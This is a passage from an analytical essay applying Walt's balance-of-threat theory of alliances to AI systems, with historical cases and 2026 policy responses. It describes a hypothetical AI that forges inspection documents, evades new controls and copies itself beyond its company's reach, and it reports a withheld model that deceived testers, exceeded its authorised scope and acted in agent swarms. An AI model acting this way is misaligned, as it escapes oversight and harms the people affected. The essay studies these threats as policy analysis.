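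If this holds outside the laboratory, an AI that seems to share its users' interests could become more independent and look more competent to them, not more threatening. Users would be right to value its competence, but they could learn much less from its apparent warmth, because developers can train a model to sound warm and a hostile system would also have reason to sound warm.

### The release that OpenAI called off

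Some evidence about an AI system's aims is much harder to fake than a friendly manner. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly shown more deception and acted beyond its authorised scope.

The decision makes the bad news more believable, because OpenAI gave up the income from a major release and companies rarely invent faults in their own products. Deception is also a more worrying finding than skill at hacking, because if a model deceives its testers, its good conduct elsewhere is weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

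But the same decision can reassure people. By Kydd's reasoning, OpenAI sent a costly signal of its own caution, since a reckless company would have released the model and taken the money. People who read the news that way will think better of OpenAI and may not think about the model at all. The tests don't settle the model's intentions either, because acting beyond its authority is consistent with a hidden aim but also with trying too hard to finish a task. Polls taken the following month found that people were clearly worried about AI, but they can't show whether this news contributed.

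A foreign government would have found it harder still to judge, because it had only a newspaper's account of a company's private tests.

### Does a threat need hostile intent?

Suppose a company tells an AI system to speed up deliveries between two countries. The system finds that port health inspections cause most of the delays, so it forges documents that let shipments skip them. A livestock disease gets through and kills half a million cattle. The system isn't hostile to farmers, but when officials introduce new documents, it learns to forge those too.

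Under Walt's theory, states may balance against a neighbour without believing that it hates them, so this system's intentions could seem threatening even though it has no malice. A government that seizes a strip of land because it fears invasion is still a danger to the people who live there. Other states want to know what it will do next and whether promises, payments or resistance would change its course, and beliefs about its motives help them predict this. The theory can therefore be applied to a machine's expected behaviour without settling whether the machine can truly want anything.

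However, a joint response to expected harm counts as balancing only if the source of the harm works around that response. Governments build flood defences together, and in 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but neither is balancing because floods and chemicals don't adapt to countermeasures. The delivery system looks for ways around new controls, so it behaves like an opponent even though it isn't hostile to anyone.

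Balancing would begin only if the company couldn't fix the problem by rewriting the system's instructions. This could happen if the system had learned that new instructions would slow deliveries and had copied itself to servers the company couldn't reach. Officials in both countries would then have to overpower it together, much as they would a hostile state.

They might be slow to see this, because the outbreak would look like an accident. It would also fit what most Americans expect of AI, since 69.5% of them expected it to have unintended harmful consequences in Eom and colleagues' survey. But the system's goal caused this harm and would cause it again. A farm minister who asked whether the system had meant to hurt anyone would get a truthful "no", and might then leave it running.

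## How the four factors combine and how well the theory predicts

The delivery system that forges health documents scores high on some of Walt's factors, because it works inside both countries' customs offices and has already done serious damage, but low on another, because it does not intend to harm anyone. Whether it should provoke a coalition depends on how much each factor counts. Walt gave no weights, and he wrote in his book that nobody can say in advance which source of threat will matter most in a particular case. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) he called threat a "function" of the four factors, while Schweller's summary in *Bandwagoning for Profit* calls it their "product". Neither was proposing a formula, but for an AI system the choice of formula changes whether the theory predicts a coalition.

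### Three rules for combining the scores

The table shows how an observer in a Western European government might score each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores are guesses made up for illustration. The Soviet Union gets only 2 for aggregate power because, by Walt's figures, it produced about 13.5% of gross world product in 1950 and the United States about 40%. The AI system has two rows because people could see it either as remote or as very near.

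| | Power | Proximity | Offence | Intentions | Sum | Product | Passes the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, about 1950 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 54 | Yes |
| United States, 1995 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 | No |
| AI that seems remote, unarmed and helpful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | No |
| AI that seems near, armed and helpful | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 18 | No |

The sum adds the four scores and the product multiplies them. The gate rules out balancing against a power whose intentions score below 2, however strong, near or well armed it is.

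The near, armed AI outranks the United States by 9 to 8 under the sum and by 18 to 9 under the product, but under the gate it provokes no balancing. If people came to believe that it was hostile, its intentions score would rise to 3 and its totals to 11 and 54, the same as the Soviet Union's. It would then provoke balancing under the gate too, even if nothing about the system itself had changed.

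To predict from these scores, we also need a cut-off at or above which a coalition forms. It has to fit the fact that the Soviet Union provoked a coalition and the United States did not. If the factors are added, cut-offs of 9, 10 and 11 all fit, and the near AI would provoke a coalition only if the cut-off were 9. If they are multiplied, any cut-off from 10 to 54 fits, and the AI would provoke one only if the cut-off were 18 or less. The AI could therefore score as more dangerous than the United States did in 1995 and still provoke no coalition.

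The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the scores ran from 0 to 2, the near AI would get 1 × 2 × 2 × 0 = 0, and the product would work just like a gate. The sum would still rank all four powers in the same order. In practice, the result depends on whether people see a helpful system as slightly threatening or not threatening at all.

Walt also thought of threats as relative, so a state balances against whichever power looks most dangerous. Even when the four factors' scores are added, a government facing a hostile neighbour that scores 11 and an AI system that scores 9 would have a reason to use the AI against the neighbour.

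### Friendly neighbours with powerful weapons

The American and Soviet cases fit all three rules, so they can't show which is right. A better test would be a power that is strong, near and well armed but seems friendly, such as the United States as Canada saw it in 1995. It would score 3 on each of the first three factors and 1 on intentions, for a sum of 10 and a product of 27. Both are higher than the near AI's, yet Canada had been allied with the United States since 1940.

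This favours the gate, but Canada is much weaker than the United States and had no nearby state to ally with, and Walt would expect a state in that position to give in anyway. The case of Britain and France avoids that problem because they are about equally strong. Each has nuclear weapons that could destroy the other's cities, and neither looks for allies against the other.

In Canada's more recent experience, only American intentions seemed to change. From late 2024, Donald Trump said repeatedly that Canada should become the 51st American state, while American power, nearness and weapons stayed much the same. In June 2025 Canada signed a security and defence partnership with the European Union, though it also kept its alliance with the United States. Trump had also imposed tariffs, so Canada was responding partly to harm it had already suffered.

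### Walt's cases

Walt concludes in *The Origins of Alliances* that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, based mainly on alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979. He coded roughly three dozen of them by whether each member was allying against the most threatening power or siding with it. The states that bandwagoned were mostly weak and isolated, as he expected.

Alliances in the region also hint at the relative weights of the factors. The United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than any Middle Eastern country, but governments there often sought a superpower's help against a neighbour. Proximity seems to have mattered more to them than aggregate power. But the neighbours were often openly hostile too, which weakens this evidence.

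Walt found that foreign aid had little effect on its own. Governments took money and weapons mainly from powers they already had reason to side with. If the same were true of AI, useful services alone wouldn't win a government's loyalty once it felt threatened. But aid was a small part of most recipients' economies, and a country could come to depend on an AI system for much more.

In his 1988 article, Walt applied the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat explained their choices better than power did. Iran is the most instructive case because it resisted a much stronger neighbour before it had a firm promise of support. In early 1946 Soviet troops were still in northern Iran, where separatists had set up their own governments. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, negotiated an oil agreement with Moscow and later brought three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party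 into his cabinet. He also kept asking American diplomats what help Iran could expect, and they mostly advised him to rely on the United Nations. In October he removed the Tudeh ministers anyway, and by the end of the year the government had sent its army to retake the north.

India likewise turned to other countries when its neighbour China attacked in the 1962 border war. It begged the United States to intervene, but China withdrew before intervention could make a difference. India then bought weapons from both superpowers, $92 million worth from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964.

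Walt also used the two world wars as evidence. At the start of the first, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of the world's industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States joined, the share opposing Germany was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the Allies outspent Germany on defence by about four and a half to one. If states joined the weaker side, these coalitions should never have grown so large. Walt explains their size by arguing that Germany's conduct made it look more dangerous than its stronger enemies. A defender of Waltz could answer that Russia was close to collapse when the United States joined the first war, so the two sides were more even than the production figures suggest.

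### Reading the threat back from the alliance

The reasoning in all these cases could be circular. If Walt inferred that a state felt threatened from the fact that it had joined an alliance, the alliance can't confirm his theory. Political scientist John Vasquez made a related complaint in 1997, arguing that scholars kept amending the theory of balancing whenever the evidence went against it, and that the move from power to threat was one such amendment. Walt replied that a theory is an improvement if it explains more cases than the one it replaces.

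Iran shows how much the theory's apparent success depends on how a state's behaviour is classified. For several months Qavam's government looked as if it was giving in to the Soviet Union. Walt judged that bringing Tudeh members into the cabinet was probably a tactical concession, and events in October support him. But if Iran had fallen under Soviet control that autumn, the same concession would have looked like bandwagoning. Walt makes a similar judgement about Turkey's behaviour towards the end of the Second World War, which he says might appear to be bandwagoning but was an attempt to get Western help against Moscow.

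One answer is to find out what leaders thought before they chose sides. Walt did some of this, citing the Shah, who told American officials in 1943 that an American guarantee would help against "the ever-growing Soviet threat", years before Iran and the United States were formal partners. Even private statements can mislead, because a government may exaggerate its fears to get help. Walt quotes a French official at the World Bank who said early in the Cold War that Europe had to keep up an "indispensable Communist scare" because it brought American money.

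The hardest case for the theory is the response to Nazi Germany. Robert Kaufman argued that it should have been an easy one because Hitler gave ample warning, yet the democracies balanced late. In *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), Glenn Snyder agreed that the 1930s do not support Walt's theory but added that the decade was hardly typical. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939.

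This reply is plausible, but it depends on perceived intentions, the factor that is hardest to measure independently of what states did. It also implies something like the gate, because Germany was already strong, near and rearming while its neighbours hesitated. But the gate can't have been completely shut, because Britain was rearming by the mid-1930s. Doubts about Hitler were enough to start internal balancing well before they produced a firm alliance.

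The theory becomes harder to test as its defenders count more things as threats. Steven David argued that weak leaders in poor countries often side with a hostile foreign power to fend off a worse enemy at home. Schweller thinks this is consistent with Walt's theory, since such a leader is still balancing against the most dangerous threat. He may be right, but if anything a leader fears can count as the threat, it is difficult to name an alliance that would prove Walt wrong. *Unity in Action*, a study of Middle Eastern alignments from 1966 to 1993, argues that problems in Walt's idea of threat led him to overstate how useful the categories of balancing and bandwagoning are.

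Explaining the outcome after the event is even easier with an AI system. An analyst could say that governments failed to act because the system had looked helpful, or that they acted because it had looked dangerous. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to record how governments saw the system, and which rule they expected to hold, before anyone knew the outcome.

### Experiments on threat perception

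Experiments avoid circularity because the researcher decides how threatening the other side is. *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) reports three experiments in Spain and the United States that varied how strong each side was and whether the two sides shared an identity. Participants saw more threat when their own side was militarily weak, and less when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the three experiments, the effect of each factor also depended on the other.

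Such an interaction is useful evidence about how the factors combine. Suppose a power scores 2 for aggregate power and 3 for proximity, and its offensive capability rises from 1 to 3. The sum rises by 2 whatever its intentions are. The product rises by 12 if its intentions score 1 (from 6 to 18) and by 36 if they score 3 (from 18 to 54). Under the gate, the added capability causes no alarm if intentions score 1. So if the effect of power depends on whether the other side seems to be "one of us", people probably aren't just adding up separate dangers. But identity is not the same as intentions, and two results out of three are too few to choose between the product and the gate.

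Survey experiments in China and the United States complicate the finding about weakness. Participants who imagined leading a powerful country saw a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening than those who imagined leading a weaker one. In the Chinese survey, imagining power also made participants' existing beliefs about the other side's aggressive intentions matter more to how threatening it seemed. If that holds for officials, the strongest governments might overestimate a danger they already suspected, which would help a coalition form. Their power would do much less to make them suspect a system they considered harmless.

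Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks came closer to varying intentions in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They described a country developing nuclear weapons to British and American respondents, varying whether it was a democracy but keeping the weapons the same. Respondents were less willing to attack the democracy's nuclear sites, partly because they found a democracy less threatening. Some would still have attacked it, though, which nobody should have done under a strict gate.

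All of these studies asked people about countries or groups of people. Respondents also risked nothing by answering, whereas a minister who proposes a coalition has to pay for it and may lose trade or votes.

### How power alone performs in Europe

*Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe, 1495–1999* (Levy and Thompson, 2005) examines how strong a leading land power must become before other great powers combine against it. The one-third threshold in Fiammenghi's security curve comes from this study. *The Preemptive Paradox* (Treistman, 2017) reports that Levy and Thompson did not find balancing more likely at lower concentrations of power, and that other scholars have put the threshold as high as half the system's resources.

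This appears to support Waltz, because power predicts balancing even without considering intentions. But the study can't show how states would have responded to a very strong power that seemed harmless throughout. Europe's leading land powers had large armies and were close to their rivals, so two of Walt's other factors were already high in nearly every case. Many of these powers also behaved aggressively as they approached dominance. Levy and Thompson later found less balancing against leading sea powers, so power can't be the whole explanation.

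The finding also leaves a long early period in which a rising power meets little organised resistance. Treistman points out that this period isn't always peaceful. Austria tried to stop Italy from unifying, and Charles XII of Sweden tried to prevent Russia's rise, although neither Italy nor Russia was close to dominating Europe. But established powers often didn't resist. Britain and France let Prussia become a great power in the mid-eighteenth century because they were busy opposing each other. Britain helped Japan modernise its army and economy. The United States came to dominate its own region without facing a coalition.

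Treistman argues that established powers worry most about present rivals, who can hurt them now, and less about a rising power, because it is still weak. This seems to fit governments that accept AI because they worry more about China. The explanation doesn't require anyone to misread the AI system's intentions, since people could suspect that it might become dangerous and still decide that their rivals were more urgent.

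### Siding with the winner, or hiding

Schweller objects that counting only threatened states misses those that join a side for gain. This objection applies directly to Walt's tests, because every state in the two regions Walt studied faced an external threat throughout the period.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose states make 100 decisions about whom to side with. Threatened states make 40 of them, joining the weaker side 30 times and the stronger side 10 times. Unthreatened states make the other 60, joining the stronger side for gain 50 times and the weaker side 10 times. A study of threatened states alone would find that they balance in 75% of their decisions, but states join the weaker side in only 40% of all 100 decisions. A power that wanted to know how much resistance to expect would need the 40% figure.

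*Bandwagoning for Profit* gives many examples of states that supported a stronger power, or stayed neutral, in return for money or territory. Before France attacked the Netherlands in 1672, Louis XIV bought the support or neutrality of almost every state that had opposed him. England's Charles II got £225,000 a year and the promise of territory, while several German princes took subsidies. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of tiny neighbouring states, and they joined him willingly.

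Schweller doubts that the coalition that finally beat Napoleon would have formed if he had left his own allies and neutral states alone. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Spain had all tried siding with him or staying on good terms, and he attacked or humiliated them anyway. If Schweller is right, coalitions don't form automatically against a rising power. This one depended on Napoleon repeatedly mistreating states that had tried to accommodate him, and a patient AI system that kept its bargains might never make that mistake.

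Schweller accepts that Walt's theory describes fairly well how threatened states behave. Walt had listed sharing the spoils as one motive for bandwagoning, and his finding about foreign aid suggests that modest rewards have little effect on which side states take. Partners who join for gain are also unreliable. Bavaria, for example, changed sides in October 1813, when Napoleon was losing. A company that supports an AI system for profit might drop it just as quickly once it became a liability, provided the company could still do without it.

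The historian Paul Schroeder argued in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-Realist Theory* (1994) that most European states facing a serious threat since 1648 balanced only as a last resort. Many hid by declaring neutrality, ignoring the danger, or hoping another state would deal with it. Others sided with the threatening power, which he thought was more common than balancing, especially among small states.

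Schroeder had also pointed out that states sometimes ally with a dangerous power to restrain it, which Walt acknowledges in *The Origins of Alliances*. From outside, such an alliance looks the same as giving in. A government that gave an AI system a formal role in return for limits on its conduct might be restraining the system or giving in to it, and nobody could be sure which until the system had a reason to break them.

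Walt's defenders can answer that hiding often fails and that states that hide may eventually balance, as Napoleon's neighbours did. Walt also softened his own categories, writing in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that balancing "does not require unremitting hostility" and that a state can align with one side and stay on friendly terms with the other. This describes real diplomacy better, but it makes cases harder to classify. If a government restricts an AI system in its army but subsidises it in its hospitals, a researcher could count the government as either balancing or bandwagoning.

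### Outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from Europe after about 1500 and the worldwide system that grew out of it. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at eight other cases, covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency for states to keep one another in balance. In many of these systems, one power came to dominate the rest.

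Ancient China is the clearest example. The state of Qin had been growing stronger for over a century, and its rivals had formed several alliances against it, but none lasted. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six remaining states one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while the others fought. According to traditional Chinese histories, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

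The rulers of these states had enough evidence of Qin's intentions, but each preferred to leave the burden of fighting to the others, and Qin offered them separate deals. An AI system that dealt with every government and company individually could divide them in much the same way just by selling each something useful.

Wohlforth and colleagues also stress that domination lasts only if a conqueror can govern what it has taken. Qin could, because its officials taxed and conscripted the people of conquered lands. It is unclear how an AI system would compare. It could put a seized data centre to work at once, without winning over a population, but it would still need people to keep the electricity on and replace broken machines.

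Walt's theory can survive these findings more easily than Waltz's. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, separates the claim that international systems tend towards balance from theories about when particular states choose to balance. He sees "mounting disconfirming evidence" against balance-of-power theory, but Walt was mostly explaining the choices of particular states. Qi's neighbours may well have found Qin more threatening than any other state and tried to resist it. For the AI argument, though, it matters little whether states tried to balance if they were conquered anyway.

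### What this means for the argument about AI

There is reasonable evidence that threatened states usually prefer balancing to giving in, but much less that states usually combine against a rising power. Many states don't feel threatened, others profit from the new power's rise, and some that do feel threatened wait for others to act. An AI system could benefit from all these responses even if Walt were entirely right about how threatened governments behave.

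Walt's list of factors also holds up fairly well. Experiments show that how threatened people feel depends on the other side's power and on their sense of who the other side is, and his Middle Eastern cases show that proximity matters. But no study establishes how much weight each factor should get. The evidence that the other factors matter only when intentions seem hostile is suggestive at best, and comes mainly from armed but friendly neighbours and the slow response to Hitler.

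The hacking incidents and the access people have given to AI systems make the table's last row more realistic than the one above it. If threats add up, this is a reason to expect balancing sooner, but if something like the gate is right, one low score is enough to prevent it. The argument that no coalition would form in time could therefore be right even though its claim that AI would score low on most factors is wrong.

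The expectation of delay has the best historical support, and it doesn't depend on Walt's theory. Britain and France neglected Prussia because of each other, and Qi stood aside in the hope of being left alone. The rising power didn't need to seem harmless in either case.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Hitler's neighbours and Qavam knew that the governments they faced could have hostile aims, even when they disagreed about what those aims were. Many people don't think an AI system could have aims of its own, so they might not ask whether its aims are hostile. But because developers can copy and test a model, they could discover hostile aims before the system acted on them. If they published what they found, people could recognise the system's hostile aims earlier than they ever did a state's.

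Researchers could test part of how the factors combine fairly cheaply, with a survey experiment. They would describe an AI system to several thousand people, varying at random how much access it has, how well it can break into secure networks, and whether it has been caught deceiving its testers. They would ask whether the respondent's government should join others in restricting the system. If hacking skill raised support for restrictions by the same amount for honest and deceptive systems, people would be adding the dangers together. If it raised support only for deceptive systems, people would be treating deception more as a condition that must be met before hacking skill matters. The researchers would learn most from asking officials the same questions, because officials would have to decide whether to join a coalition.

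## How governments and companies have responded so far

In 2026, some officials had to decide how to respond to AI, rather than say in a survey what they would do, because AI agents had broken into real companies and many of the people building AI wanted governments to help slow its development. Their decisions are hard to classify because the same measure can restrain an AI system, a company or a foreign government.

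### What would count as balancing

For the utility with the suspect grid software, internal balancing would mean monitoring the software, practising running the grid by hand, and keeping an off switch that the software can't reach. Fixing ordinary security flaws is a weaker sign of balancing, because a government would do that anyway to keep out human hackers.

Restricting the country's own best models is a stronger sign, but the reason for doing it still matters. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, which suggests that officials were worried about who would use the models.

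External balancing would be an agreement between rivals to restrain AI systems rather than each other. For example, the United States and China could each promise to shut down any escaped system on their territory as soon as the other asked. An alliance of democracies to stay ahead of China in AI wouldn't qualify, because it would be aimed at China.

A general who lets an AI choose targets because the enemy's AI chooses faster is balancing against the enemy, which is probably how he would describe it, but he is also bandwagoning with the AI. Anthropic does something similar for commercial advantage when it lets Claude lead more of its research, though its staff could still take the work back.

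### MIRI's proposed coalition

The fullest proposal for a coalition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. *The Coalition* (2025) explains the reasoning behind an international agreement that MIRI's staff drafted. Under the agreement, the United States and China would probably lead other countries in halting the advance of AI until somebody knew how to continue safely.

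MIRI compares international cooperation to halt AI with military coalitions that rivals formed against a common enemy. Its examples are Athens and Sparta against Persia, Spain and Venice against the Ottomans, Britain and France against Russia in the Crimean War, the Allies in each world war, China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan, and the countries that fought ISIS from 2014. Some of these partners had been fighting each other shortly before they joined forces. MIRI argues that if governments thought superintelligence was at least as dangerous as Nazi Germany, they would again set aside old grievances. They might also accept large costs. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI to cost far less.

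MIRI proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence temporarily while members work out how to build it safely. It imagines a world in which one of the two great powers is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate, while some companies and states still want to build it. Threats might not stop people who expected unlimited wealth and power, so members would have to make unsafe development impossible rather than rely on deterrence. For this reason MIRI considers nuclear non-proliferation a poor comparison, because it let a few countries keep their bombs, while MIRI's agreement would bind the superpowers too.

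The historical cases are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. All of them are coalitions that did form, so they can't show how often rivals fail to unite, as Qin's neighbours failed to. Most also formed after the enemy struck. Spain and Venice joined forces after the Ottomans invaded Cyprus, Britain and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the coalition against ISIS formed after the group took Mosul. China's Nationalists and Communists agreed to cooperate five years after Japan seized Manchuria, and only after two generals kidnapped the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek. The Greeks did organise before Xerxes' army arrived, but Persia had already invaded once, and many Greek cities still submitted or stayed neutral.

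MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat "isn't clear, external, or actually defeatable". It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, hopefully soon enough to act on. To make it seem external, MIRI suggests imagining a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. The image comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Quartz counted 12 uses of it in his January 2026 essay, which it thought read like a threat assessment. The image may help because people know how to fear a country, but this one would be on the members' own soil and they would be making money from it.

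A state that joined MIRI's coalition would have to give up some of its own AI projects, which would leave it weaker against any member that cheated. By contrast, when Britain built bombers to fight Germany, it also became stronger against everyone else. Joining the coalition might therefore require more trust between rivals than arming together against a shared enemy.

As long as the coalition prevented a superintelligence, its opponents would also be human. They would be companies, and perhaps governments, that meant no harm. Acting before a superintelligence existed would solve the problem of timing, but the coalition's members would be relying on a forecast, with no strength, reach or conduct to observe. Walt's theory is about how states respond to powers they can already see.

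### What the companies and their staff wanted

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted.

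The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented payoffs, two labs each choose between slowing down and racing. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each lab gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

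If inspectors would catch a cheating lab so quickly that racing alone was worth only 2.5, a lab that expected the other to slow down would do better by slowing down too. It would still race if it expected the other to race. The tools that the signatories wanted could help in this way. They would let people who were already afraid of AI act on that fear, without making anyone more afraid.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the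 entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The evaluators would do the job of the inspectors in the two-lab example.

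Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He added that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. His plan therefore has people balancing against dangerous AI systems with the help of safer ones, while democracies balance against China. A government could attempt all of this at once, but withholding more chips from China would give Chinese leaders more reason to doubt that the plan was about AI.

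Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, describing Dario Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In the United States, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

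Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to giving Amodei so much power. Karpf thought the industry was the power that needed checking. Amodei could still be right about AI, but some of the people who might have joined him against AI were more suspicious of him than of the technology.

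On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are also meant to stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.

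Trump's "super intelligence" accord has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon own many of the data centres in which AI models run, so they could be more useful than most governments to a coalition against a rising AI system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

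Much of the accord resembles what a car maker might promise after a recall. The part about break-ins is different because an AI system, unlike a car, might look for ways around its safeguards.

### Washington and Beijing

The coalition MIRI has in mind would need the United States and China at its centre. Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step towards cooperation when they met in Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

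Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected governments to report an autonomous agent that got into systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought they would concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also included deliberate attacks, in which the danger would come from the person using the AI. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. Without such rules, the channel would carry only what companies chose to reveal, which is how India had already learned of intrusions.

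ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent wanted the US-China dialogue on AI to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and keeping them under human control. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he had also said that they could discuss AI agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

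Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Xi had made a narrower agreement with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

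The Shenzhen agreement is probably the closest that two rivals came to external balancing in 2026, because both said they would withhold a kind of power from AI systems. It is also a promise not to bandwagon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their adversaries. He also agreed that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had set clear limits.

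But neither country could easily check that the other was keeping the promise. Even an officer who has only ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is taking part in the decision. The two leaders may also have been thinking more about an accidental war with each other than about AI gaining power.

On 16 November, days before the meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent applied the general's reasoning to a whole country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that America's lead in AI was its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

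CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump refused in September to put "brakes" on AI because he wanted to keep the American lead over China. When the accord was signed, he predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements to watch. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News both he and Xi wanted regulations, but it is unclear what he had in mind. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, went further and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

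Xi sounded more cautious than Trump. In September he said AI must always remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. His government also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which could protect people from AI and would limit American influence.

### Which dangers people named

The table compares the responses. None of the people responsible for them used Walt's terms, so the table includes a factor only if they raised something close to it.

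| Response | Main danger | Walt's factors | Who must change what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's coalition | Superintelligence that destroys everyone | Aggregate power, offensive capability | Every developer, including the superpowers |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI development that outruns oversight | Growing aggregate power | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's September essay | Self-improving AI and rogue swarms | Aggregate power, offensive capability, signs of bad intentions | Leading companies, then governments |
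| White House accord | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Offensive capability, unauthorised access | Companies that volunteered |
| US–China incident channel | Rogue agents, accidents and attacks | Offensive capability, unauthorised access | Both governments |
| Shenzhen agreement | Weapons acting without people | Offensive capability | Both armed forces |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | China winning | China's aggregate power | Nobody |

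Offensive capability appears most often in these documents, perhaps because the hacking incidents of 2026 provided evidence of it. Proximity appears only as unauthorised access. The accord and the channel cover agents that break in, but many more agents work inside organisations that gave them access. Rules based on these documents would apply to the Hugging Face attackers but could easily miss the grid software.

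Amodei came closest to discussing intentions, because he described what the agents were willing to do for each other. But he called the problem misalignment, a word engineers also use for systems that learned the wrong goal, so a reader could accept everything he wrote about the swarm and still think of its behavior as a fault to repair.

### Fear of AI and fear of each other

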